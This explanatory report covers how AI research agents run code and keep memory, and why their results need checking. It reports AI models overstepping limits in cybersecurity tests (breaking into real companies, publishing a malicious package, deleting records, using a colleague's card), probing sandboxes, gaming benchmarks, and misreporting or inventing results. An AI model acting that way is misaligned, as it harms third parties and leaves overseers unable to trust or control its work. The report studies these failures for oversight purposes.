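# Reliability and oversight of AI research agents that run code freely and keep persistent memory

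## How research agents run code and store what they find

A research agent is a language model that works in a loop on a research task. It plans the work, calls other programs to carry out steps such as searching the literature or analysing a dataset, reads the results, and continues until the task is done. A chatbot uses the same kind of model to answer one message at a time, whereas a research agent may take hundreds of steps before it reports to anyone. Developers now build agents that run for hours or days. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announces the AI company's newest models, reports that they formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it in a form a computer can check line by line.

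Research agents can usually write and run their own code, often without a person approving each command, and save files to read again later. Long research depends on both abilities, and both affect how much people can rely on the results.

*Argus* (2026), which describes a recent agent system, traces the design to two projects from 2023, Toolformer and ReAct. Toolformer was a model that learned when to call an outside tool, and ReAct alternated written reasoning with actions. In 2024, SWE-agent and OpenHands let models work on entire codebases. Two other projects from 2023 dealt with memory. Reflexion kept feedback from one attempt for use in the next, and Voyager built a library of working code that it could reuse.

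### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), describes how the loop works in Codex, the company's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt, a long text containing the standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the folder the agent is working in, and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a program. If the response is a tool call, the harness runs the program, adds the output to the end of the prompt as text, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model then generates its next response, and the loop ends when a response contains no tool call.

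Suppose the task is to find the average blood pressure in a table of patients. The model writes a few lines of code that load the table and compute the mean. The harness runs them and returns the output to the model, such as "mean = 132.4". The model may then answer, or it may write more code to look for faulty entries if the figure seems too high.

The model doesn't run the code itself and receives only the text that comes back. If a program changes a million rows of data, writes them to a new file and prints the word "done", only that word enters the prompt. Agents are designed this way because large datasets would overload the model. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, analyses large databases by writing targeted queries, storing the results, and looking at the first or last few lines of a file without loading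 the rest. An agent can therefore finish a long analysis without having read most of its data.

### Why long tasks outgrow the context window

Every pass through the loop makes the prompt longer, and the model's context window limits how much text it can handle at once, including both what it reads and what it writes. Engineers measure the window in tokens, pieces of text on average a little shorter than an English word. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile of a leading model by an independent testing firm, lists a window of one million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages.

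A long task can fill even a one-million-token context window. If each tool call adds 2,000 tokens, 500 calls fill it, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls for a single request. Cost grows faster than the prompt does, because the harness resends the full prompt on every pass. If each pass adds *c* tokens, the model receives roughly *c* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* passes, or about 250 million in this example. Reusing the computation from earlier passes removes much of this expense but doesn't enlarge the window.

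Anthropic warns users of Claude Code that performance drops as the context window fills, and that the window holds every message, every file the model reads and every command output. Engineers call one part of this problem context rot, meaning that the model recalls any given piece of information less accurately as the number of tokens in the window grows. Anthropic says this happens because the model has to relate every token to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, and because its training contained more short texts than long ones. The decline is gradual and differs between models, but the company reports it in all of them.

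The usual remedy is compaction. When the prompt nears a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Claude Code has the model summarise its history, keeping design decisions and unsolved bugs and dropping repetitive tool outputs, and then adds back the five most recently used files. Anthropic acknowledges that a summary may omit a detail whose importance only becomes clear later. On a task lasting days, the harness compacts the prompt many times, so the agent may work from a summary of earlier summaries.

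Another remedy is to divide the work. A lead agent gives a narrow task to a sub-agent, a second copy of the loop with an empty context window. The sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens on the task, but it returns a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000. This keeps the lead agent's window clear, but the lead agent sees almost none of what the sub-agent saw.

### Where agents keep what they find

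Because the context window is temporary, agents keep persistent memory, which is anything they store outside the window and read again later. In most research agents, it consists of ordinary files.

Notes and plans are the simplest form of persistent memory. The agent keeps a to-do list or a running file of decisions and progress, and reads it after each compaction. In an example from Anthropic, a model playing Pokémon kept tallies over thousands of moves and mapped the areas it had explored. After its context was reset, it read its notes and resumed hours-long training sessions in the game. For software work, Anthropic had one agent break a specification into a list of tasks, while another completed them one by one and left files that the next session could use to continue the work.

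Research also produces data files and cached outputs, which are results the agent stores to avoid computing them again. Examples include cleaned datasets, the weights of trained models and tables of intermediate figures. Notes cannot replace these files. In *ScienceFlow* (2026), which describes an agent for long machine-learning projects, a team at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab argues that a written summary can compress what happened, but nobody can use it to rebuild the working files needed to resume the job.

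Many agents keep their programs in a code repository, a folder with software that records each set of changes, called a commit, along with a short message. The repository stores the tools the agent has made, and an agent starting a new session can read the list of commits to learn what was done in the last one. InfoQ (2026) quotes the developer Artem Bredikhin, who said of long-running coding agents that "every new context window is amnesia" and named commit-by-commit progress as one of the solutions.

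A searchable store of past attempts helps an agent avoid repeating its failures. Arbor, the system in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), arranges its attempts as a tree. Each node holds a hypothesis, the version of the code that tested it, the result, a score and the lesson learned. The agent extends promising branches and prunes the others. *AutoSci* (2026) describes a store that keeps papers, methods, experiments and reviews from one project available for the next.

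Persistent memory changes what a person has to check. If an agent forgets everything between tasks, its designer can reason about each task separately. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, that this approach fails once a stored record can shape what the agent does weeks later. They sorted 435 works on the subject and found that researchers had paid more attention to gathering and retrieving stored information than to controlling, repairing or discarding it.

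### Kosmos, a twelve-hour run

Kosmos is an agent for scientific data analysis that Edison Scientific released in November 2025. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad research objective. Kosmos then works for up to 12 hours without further guidance and produces three or four written reports.

Kosmos, a research agent described by Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), works in cycles. Each cycle launches up to ten tasks in parallel, some for a data analysis agent that writes and runs code and some for a literature search agent that reads papers. Kosmos adds summaries of their outputs to what its developers call a structured world model, which it then consults to choose the next cycle's tasks. "World model" often means a system that predicts the effects of actions, but here it works mainly as a shared notebook, the only place where findings from one part of the system reach the others.

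An average Kosmos run involves 166 rounds of data analysis and 36 of literature search, about 200 agent runs in all. Together, these execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. In *Kosmos*, the company's announcement, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) say this amounts to tens of millions of tokens of text, many times what fits in any current context window. They say the world model overcomes that limit, which had stopped the group's earlier agent, Robin, after far fewer steps.

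One published Kosmos run shows how findings build on each other. The scientists asked why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where damage linked to Alzheimer's disease first appears, are so vulnerable in ageing, and provided data on gene activity in the brains of mice. An early analysis found that a gene called Atp10a was more active in these neurons than in comparable ones elsewhere in the cortex. A literature search identified it as the gene for a flippase, a protein that helps keep certain fat molecules on the inner side of the cell membrane. A later analysis found that the gene's activity fell with age. Kosmos then tested whether other flippases compensated, found that nine more had also declined, and proposed that fat molecules exposed on the outside of the cell signal immune cells to remove the neuron. If the early analysis had picked out the wrong gene, the literature search and later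 tests would have investigated the wrong gene too.

A single Kosmos run produces far more work than a person would normally check. Mitchener and colleagues allow 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for a data analysis. At those rates, one run equals about 700 hours of human work, or four months full-time. Every statement in a Kosmos report cites either a paper or the notebook of code behind it, so a reader can trace any claim to its source, but scientists who checked a sample of the statements found about a fifth of them inaccurate. Rodriques and Hinks write that the longer Kosmos runs, the more likely it is to get sidetracked by a spurious correlation.

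### What newer systems have added

Edison has since rebuilt Kosmos around code. The 2025 version passed each task to a specialised agent with tools that people had made for it. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent in the new version has essentially one tool, which executes whatever code the agent writes. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with its own software, internet access and files. Sub-agents run in separate sandboxes but share one persistent file system, so a file that one saves is immediately available to the others. Unlike the 2025 version, the new one lets people talk to it and correct its course while it works.

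Other developers have concentrated on saving more of the research. ScienceFlow stores a checkpoint, a copy of the whole state of the work, whenever the agent produces a result that the system can score. Its designers write each stored state as

*s* = (*W*, *m*, *e*, *ℓ*)

where *W* is the folder with all its code and data, *m* the agent's condensed notes, *e* the score, and *ℓ* the record of time and computing power spent. When the context window is nearly full, or the model stops calling tools, the agent chooses whether to continue from where it is or return to an earlier checkpoint. *Epi* (2026) extends a single investigation over many sessions of the model, and lists what a new session must be able to recover: jobs that are still running, code, intermediate results, and the reasons for earlier decisions. Few of the older designs kept that last item in any systematic way. *Argus* adds a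 gate in front of the memory. The part of the system that does the work can only propose an update, and a review step decides what the memory will keep.

The models have also improved. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, stays focused over millions of tokens and uses its own notes to improve its work. The accuracy of those notes matters more as an agent makes better use of them.

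### An invented three-day study

In a hypothetical case, four hospitals give a research agent the records of 60,000 patients and ask whether a common drug harms the kidneys. The main measurement is creatinine, a substance whose level in the blood rises when the kidneys work poorly. Some hospitals record it in milligrams per decilitre and others in micromoles per litre, which gives a number about 88 times larger for the same blood sample.

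On the first day the agent writes a program that merges the four sets of records, removes duplicate patients, converts creatinine to a single unit and drops incomplete entries. The program finishes without an error message and prints the number of remaining patients. The agent looks at the first few rows, saves the table as a new file, and adds one line to its notes: "Data cleaned, units harmonised, use this file for all analyses."

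Over the three days it builds thirty analyses on that file. It compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not, repeats the comparison by age and by hospital, fits statistical models, and draws charts. Several of the later analyses start from numbers that earlier ones saved. By the second day, compaction has cleared the cleaning step from the context window. The cleaning program is still in the folder, but the agent has no particular reason to open it because the note lists the job as finished. On the third day the agent writes its report and cites the code behind each claim. The code for all thirty analyses starts by loading the cleaned file or a result that came from it.

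The hospitals' researchers receive a report whose analyses agree with one another and whose citations all work, so an error in the cleaned file might go unnoticed.

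## What unrestricted code execution allows an agent to do

In the invented kidney study, the agent had unrestricted code execution, meaning it could run any program it wrote without a list of approved commands or a person confirming each step. Nobody approved the program that merged the hospital records before it ran. The rebuilt Kosmos has much the same freedom.

Some developers allow agents to do far less. *RMA* (2026) describes an agent for research mathematics that can search the web, read files and run the few commands needed to turn a proof into a finished document. The software automatically blocks everything else, and during tests a person reviewed each web page before the agent could use it. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own machine-learning experiments. Before each program runs, a checker scans it for forbidden operations, such as starting another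 program, opening a network connection or deleting a folder.

### Reach, permission and belief

"Unrestricted" describes which commands an agent may run, but people also use it to describe what those commands can affect. It helps to distinguish what an agent is permitted to do, what it can affect, and what its operators believe it can affect.

The technical setup determines an agent's reach, which is everything its code can read, change or use, including files, network connections, credentials such as passwords and access keys, and computing time. A program normally inherits a good deal of access from the computer it runs on, so a sandbox has a lot to cut off. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command-line system for AI agents that exposes only chosen folders and sends all network traffic through a proxy, a relay that can inspect and block it. The system also stops the agent's code from communicating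 with other programs on the host computer, and clears the inherited settings in which people often store access keys. The same limits apply to any program the agent's code starts, because the agent could otherwise get around them by launching a second program.

An agent's instructions determine what it is permitted to do, but changing them doesn't change what its code can access. If hospitals tell an agent to use only last year's records but leave ten years of records in its folder, its code can still open all of them.

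Operators choose precautions based on what they believe the agent can reach. If they think it has no network access, they have little reason to monitor the network or tell the agent which websites to avoid. If they are wrong, they may not find out for a long time, because a run that never uses the network looks the same whether the connection is open or closed.

One remedy is to test what a sandbox can reach. In the training system that *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes, every sandbox first tries to contact three internal addresses where cloud companies keep information about the rented computer. These addresses should be unreachable, and if any of them responds, the system cancels the run. *Arctic-SWE* also warns against relying on a setting that tells programs to use a proxy, because the model can see and remove it. The network itself has to block other routes.

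### What each kind of access adds

The most basic form of access is a shell, which lets the agent run operating system commands. The agent can then combine programs in different languages, organise its files, start long jobs and repair a broken installation. It can also overwrite the original data with one wrong command, or read a file that the operators forgot was there. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* addresses an example of the second risk. The benchmark tests agents on fixing old software bugs, but the usual setup left each project's full history in the sandbox, where an agent could look up the later fix. The Center's version hides the history while the agent works and restores it for marking.

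An agent that is allowed to install packages (ready-made collections of code) can use methods it would otherwise have to write itself, such as survival statistics for a study of kidney failure. Installing a package can also run a stranger's code with the same access as the agent's own. Registries, the public sites that distribute packages, can also leak test answers. *Avalon-M1* (2026) found that in one set of programming tasks, the registry would supply any later version of the project that the agent was supposed to repair. The developers concluded that each task needed its own network rules, because a site that is harmless in one task may contain the solution to another.

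Internet access lets an agent read new papers, download public datasets and fetch trained models. It also lets the agent send out confidential data, change things on other people's systems and look up answers it was supposed to work out itself. Some developers therefore allow internet access for only part of the work. By default, AutoResearchClaw has access while it installs packages and collects data, and loses it before the experiment begins. To make this practical, the developers install more than 80 scientific packages in advance.

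Credentials let the agent use private databases, journal subscriptions and rented computers. The service usually can't tell the agent from the person whose credentials it uses, so the agent gets all of that person's rights unless someone has issued it credentials with fewer permissions. Anthropic gives an example from training its model Claude Mythos 5 on simulated websites. The model had to buy a ticket and had no payment card, but it had access to a colleague's. It wrote in its reasoning that using the card might be financial misuse, then used it anyway on the grounds that this was only a sandbox. No real person lost money, but the model treated access to the card as enough reason to use it.

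The last common grant is a budget of computing time, paid requests to other services, or money. A larger budget lets the agent test more ideas and train larger models, but it also lets a faulty program repeat an expensive job all night. AutoResearchClaw limits each experiment to 8 gigabytes of memory and, by default, five to ten minutes. More computing can also lead to more false findings. If an agent runs 20 independent statistical tests on data with no real effects, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

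### Isolation does not make a result correct

A sandbox limits which systems and data code can reach, but it doesn't prevent errors in the code's calculations. If the hospitals ran the kidney study in a perfectly sealed sandbox, the agent could not damage their live records or publish a patient's name. It could still mix up the two units of creatinine, and every later analysis would be just as wrong as it would be without the sandbox.

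Closing the network does stop agents from finding a test's answers online, which is one source of invalid results. *Glasseek* (2026) measured the effect on agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. One of them, Agents-A1, tried to open material related to the benchmark in 11.2% of its runs. In those runs it answered 91.6% of questions correctly, but only 46.5% once the researchers had closed the routes to the answers. Its overall score fell from 63.4% to 58.3%, about what a 45.1-point drop on 11.2% of the questions would produce. Similarly, NIST, the US standards agency, reports that when the testing company Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%.

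An agent without network access may still find answers inside the sandbox, such as a fix recorded in the project's history. Jain, who works at the coding company Cursor, found in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix from the web or the project's history in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro. *Arctic-SWE* reports that closing both routes lowered one model's score from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model from 74.7% to 54.0%.

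Operators therefore have two separate things to check: whether the agent can harm anything outside the sandbox, and whether its results are right.

### Four tests that reached real systems

The clearest recent cases of harm outside a sandbox come from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In September, after searching more of its transcripts, the company disclosed a fourth incident.

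All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environments. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic ran them without the cybersecurity safeguards it adds to its public products.

The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, and both companies believed this. But a misconfiguration, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular, had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

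In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag and turned to a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. The model then reached a security company's database.

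The other two incidents began after the target became unreachable. In one, the test environment switched off an internal research model's target after 24 hours, as it was set to do. The model looked for the target elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work. It then gained access to an outside organisation's system and read one person's private information. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

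### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models' written reasoning often described the internet as simulated, so they seemed to have acted on false information from the prompt. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped by itself.

In the September report, Anthropic withdrew much of this account. It said it should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed when the only evidence was what Claude had said. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Biased reasoning is a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness is persisting with a task even when this could cause harm.

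The evidence for biased reasoning comes from an experiment with Mythos 5. Researchers showed the tool outputs from its run to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the earlier history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system, but during the run itself, the model had clearly read them that way in only about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but rarely did so when it was already pursuing a plan.

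To study recklessness, the researchers replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of them, much as before. It stopped acting outside the sandbox only when a line in the tool output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of the replays.

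Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real, but treated it as a permitted part of the exercise because the test network could reach it and the names matched. In replays, the model engaged with the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was several years old made almost no difference. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

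The replays also made the July account less encouraging. When Anthropic restarted the internal research model from the point where it had recognised the real company, the model backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

The exact percentages are less certain than the differences between conditions, because each replay starts from a history in which the model has already made many choices, and Anthropic used other models to grade the outcomes. Still, the prompt's false statement is unlikely to be the only cause, since Mythos 5 often continued when the evidence contradicted the statement.

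Anthropic has not found a single root cause for the biased reasoning. It suspects that flawed training tasks, which reward a model for cheating, contributed to the boundary-crossing. The company had also prepared training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but it released a version of Mythos 5 trained without them, partly because it feared that they made the model lazy. It now thinks this was a mistake. Anthropic also believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred in a properly isolated environment, without the open connection.

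### Anthropic's advice on sandboxes and instructions

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published between the two accounts, admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It asks outside organisations that run cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's unreleased models to change several practices.

Anthropic recommends that a prompt say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the model can in fact reach the internet, the second wording is false and gives the model a reason to doubt that the systems it finds are real. The first is an instruction that applies whether or not the connection is open. Anthropic also wants every prompt to state which targets and actions are allowed.

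Operators should check that the sandbox is closed before every evaluation, and keep access keys outside it. Before the tests begin, they should ask the model to look for a way out under close supervision and with no internet connection. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. During the run, a monitor that has been given the limits set for the model should alert a person and end the exercise if the model crosses them.

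Better-worded instructions have a limited effect. In further replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A research agent may take hundreds of steps after reading its instructions. However, Anthropic placed these reminders in runs that had already gone wrong, so an instruction given at the start might have more effect.

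A simulated version of the exercise tested that possibility more closely. It stated the limits, but a model could solve the exercise only by exceeding them. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, since the software running the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

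Even when operators know what an agent can reach, it may go beyond its intended scope. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was its usual practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute has since changed its practice on internet access.

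### How far the incidents apply to research

Unlike ordinary research, a cybersecurity exercise asks the model to attack something. The models also ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in normal use, and nothing in these incidents suggests that an agent analysing blood tests would break into companies' systems.

Research agents run for many hours and meet obstacles, such as a missing dataset, a server that is down, or a question that the supplied data can't answer. Anthropic tested models in similar conditions with simulated tasks in software engineering, data work, machine learning, and running computer systems. The models could finish these tasks only by probing or breaking out of the sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to do so in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

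A laboratory can't use these percentages to estimate how often its own agent will cross a boundary, because Anthropic deliberately made every task impossible. They show that a model may cross one without any instruction to attack. They also vary so much between models that a laboratory can't assume its agent will behave like one tested elsewhere.

### Kosmos and the protein benchmark

Internet access can also ruin a research result without harming anyone. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) compared their own research agent with several others, including Kosmos. One task used ProteinGym, a public collection of 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how small changes to a protein affect its function. The agents received about 555,000 altered proteins with their measured effects, known as labels. They had to build a model to predict the withheld labels of about 141,000 others.

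The researchers left Kosmos out of the comparison after discovering that its run had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet. This happened without any malfunction, since the data were public and downloading public data is a normal part of research.

Researchers hold back labels to estimate how well a model will predict the effects of changes that nobody has measured. The estimate is valid only if those labels have no influence on the model. The score here was a rank correlation, which equals 1 when the predicted order of effects matches the measured order exactly. A program that copied the downloaded labels would score 1 and be useless for a new protein. An agent that copied nothing could still use the labels to choose between two models, which would raise its score by an unknown amount. Researchers can't subtract that amount afterwards, so they have to discard the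 result or repeat the run.

The same download could be proper in another project, since a doctor who wants to know what a mutation does should look up the measurement if one exists. The labels were real measurements, but a score obtained by using them was not evidence that Kosmos could predict unmeasured effects.

Online material can also compromise a test to different degrees. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal only the benchmark's name, pages that contain the source of a question, and pages that give both the question and the answer. A source article may make the question easier by narrowing the search. The paper classifies the evaluation as invalid if the agent finds a page that gives both the question and the answer.

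The exclusion doesn't show that Kosmos is a weak research agent. On another task, classifying variable stars, it scored 85.1% against 86.2% for DiscoveryAgent, a difference small enough to be chance. DiscoveryAgent also had trouble with the protein data. In an earlier run, it downloaded held-back measurements despite instructions to avoid them, so Queen and colleagues restored an earlier state of that run and blocked the web addresses known to hold ProteinGym results.

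Such a block works only for copies someone has already found. In the tests *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes, a proxy blocks known sources of the answers and logs every web request. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some sources, so a reviewer checks the logs after each run for any the proxy did not block.

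## Silent errors in code that runs without complaint

Hiding a benchmark's answers from an agent protects its score from one kind of contamination, but the agent's own code can still compute the wrong thing. The cleaning program in the invented kidney study drops incomplete entries. If it counted patients who died before a second blood test as incomplete, it would remove some of the sickest patients, and the drug could look safer than it is. The program would still finish normally and print a plausible number of remaining patients.

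A silent error is a wrong result from a step that finished normally and gave no warning. The result includes both the output and the agent's description of it. If a program correctly measures a model's accuracy under one setting but the agent records it under another, the saved result is wrong even though the number is accurate.

An error may stay silent at first and show only later in the run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, on command-line tasks. In each run they marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point of no recovery at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16. The researchers knew which runs had failed because every task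 came with a test of the final result, which open research questions usually lack.

### How silent errors differ from other failures

A crash is the easiest failure to notice because the program doesn't finish. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, examined the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. Five of its 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. An agent can turn a crash into a silent error by fixing it badly. For example, if a program crashes on a missing blood test result and the agent replaces every missing value with zero, the program will run, but the average result will be too low.

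To tell a silent error from an invented result, a reviewer can look for the run that produced the number. If a paper reports an accuracy of 83% and a program printed that figure after reading the wrong column of the data, the error is silent. If no program printed it, the agent made it up, as the AI Scientist did in several of the manuscripts that Beel and colleagues read.

Deliberate gaming of a score has a different cause from a careless mistake. One way to tell them apart is to change the scoring so that a shortcut no longer raises the score, then see whether the agent still takes it. A careless mistake should be about as common as before. In an Anthropic experiment, automated researchers sent predictions to a server and received scores. On maths and coding tasks, they found ways to score well without using the kind of method under study. When Anthropic limited the number of submissions,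 the agents rationed them and kept using the same tricks, unless the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Agents making accidental errors would not adapt to the rules in this way. Gaming is harder to distinguish from error when an agent picks an easier dataset that both saves time and raises its score.

Honest statistical uncertainty shrinks as the data grow. If an estimate has a fixed bias *b* and each observation has random variation σ, its expected squared error with *n* independent observations is

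*b*² + σ²/*n*

Quadrupling the number of patients in the kidney study would halve the random error, but the bias from dropping patients who died would remain. The narrower margin of error would make the wrong answer look more certain.

### A setting that changed after the agent saved it

Other software on the same computer can introduce an error even when the agent's code is right. An O'Reilly article describes an overnight run of autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's project. The agent repeatedly edits one training program, trains a small model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model's score on held-back data improves.

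By morning the agent had run 40 experiments, kept nine of its changes and reduced the model's error by 5.9%. Experiments 30 to 38 had produced nothing worth keeping, so the developer read the logs. Each time the agent set the learning rate to 0.5 and saved the file, a linter changed it to 0.3 before the program ran. The learning rate controls how far each training step adjusts the model, and a linter is a tool that checks code and often tidies it automatically. The agent checked the changes recorded in its code repository, but not the file's contents when the program started.

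The affected experiments measured models trained at a rate of 0.3, but the agent attributed the results to a rate of 0.5. Comparisons among these experiments may have been fair because they all used the same rate, but comparisons with experiments run before the linter interfered were unfair. The agent also could not have learned anything by raising the rate back to 0.5.

The developer estimates the loss at about four hours of computing and plans to check the file before every experiment. This is one person's account, and the article doesn't explain why a linter would change a number. Progress may also have stalled for another reason, since tuning usually slows once an agent has found the easy improvements. The mismatch between the saved setting and the one that ran would be an error either way.

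### Code that drifts from the plan

In other cases the agent itself writes code that departs from the plan. One of the AI Scientist's experiments involved cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will perform on new data. A researcher divides the data into *k* parts, called folds, and trains the model *k* times, leaving out a different fold each time. The estimate is the average error on the omitted folds. Each training uses (*k* − 1)/*k* of the data, so if training time is proportional to the amount of data, the procedure takes as long as *k* − 1 trainings on the full dataset, and five folds take four times as long as two.

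Beel and colleagues gave the system the idea of adjusting the number of folds to save energy. The plan was to try 2, 3, 4 and 5 folds, but the code always used 2. The program ran, but with only one setting it could not show whether using fewer folds was as reliable as using more. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) discuss the same case in *From Fluent to Verifiable* and point out that the finished paper still described the broader evaluation.

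Rasheed and colleagues blame the way such systems store their plans. The requirement to test several values existed only as text in the prompt, and a model is less likely to use an early instruction as the prompt grows. A second agent that reviews the paper may also miss the problem, because it checks whether the paper is internally consistent and relies on the same records as the writer. This explanation is plausible, but they did not repeat the experiment with the plan stored differently to test it.

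The AI Scientist ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) saw similar drift with newer models: Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 for writing and running code. Three of their four attempts to turn an idea into a machine-learning paper failed. The fourth produced a paper that passed review at a conference for research by AI systems.

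One failed attempt was supposed to combine a learned model of an environment with a planner that searches through possible actions. When training was running into time limits with only 1% of its steps done, the coding agent decided to rewrite the program around a simpler, standard method, which would have removed the combination being tested. Trehan and Chopra found that the agent often treated slow training as a fault to fix, and that it simplified its work when it had to rewrite a long program.

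They describe five other recurring failures. The agents fell back on outdated software from their training data despite instructions to use newer versions. They lost track of earlier decisions and changed settings that the plan had already fixed. They lacked practical knowledge of the field, designed weak experiments, and announced success when the results were plainly broken. One agent declared its hypothesis validated because the error was exactly zero, but the zero came from a dummy reward signal. The agents that judged the results had relied on summary reports written during the experiments without examining the raw logs.

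The study covered only four research ideas and included no systematic count of failures, so it can't show how common each failure is. It does show that drift can begin as a reasonable response to a practical obstacle, such as a program that would take too long to run.

### Easier methods and smaller datasets

An agent may also replace the requested method with an easier one. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 111 tasks from 20 published astrophysics papers. Agents received the data and each paper with its key results hidden, and had up to six hours to reproduce the findings. One of the simplest tasks was to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the correct answer was 864,268. A program that left out one condition would also print a large whole number, and a reader who didn't know the answer would have no reason to doubt it.

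Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the seven models, completed 88% of the tasks but scored only 22% for correct answers. Not all of this gap comes from silent errors, because some of the wrong answers were guesses or results that the agents knew to be incomplete. Astrophysicists who read the runs found that agents often misunderstood a procedure, left out a step, or knowingly wrote a simplified version even when the instructions gave the full method. Agents also sometimes falsely claimed to have carried out a procedure, such as visual inspection. Ye and colleagues warn that other readers may miss procedural errors that experts can identify.

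Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that write whole papers for undisclosed changes to the data. The systems were Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the successor to the system that Beel and colleagues examined. To make sure the models had not seen the task in training, they invented one. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The system had to write a program that learned to predict the labels from examples.

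The researchers then reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the system. If a program gets a share *a* of the true labels right, and a share *q* of the test labels are reversed at random, its expected score is

*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q*

If a fraction *q* of the test labels are reversed, a program that has learned the rule perfectly scores 1 − *q*, or 80% when a fifth are reversed. A score well above this limit means the program saw the test labels or the system didn't use the full test set.

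Neither system looked at the test labels during training. But The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of its 20 runs, and in four of those it reported 97% to 100% where the limit was 70% or 80%. In all five runs, it had used only part of the data or generated a new dataset, and it did not always disclose this in its papers.

Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed them. In one run it used a subset of the data and scored 71%, just above the limit of 70%. In the other it generated its own data, saying in the logs that this would speed up training or prototyping. That run scored 66%, so checking the score against the limit would not have exposed the change.

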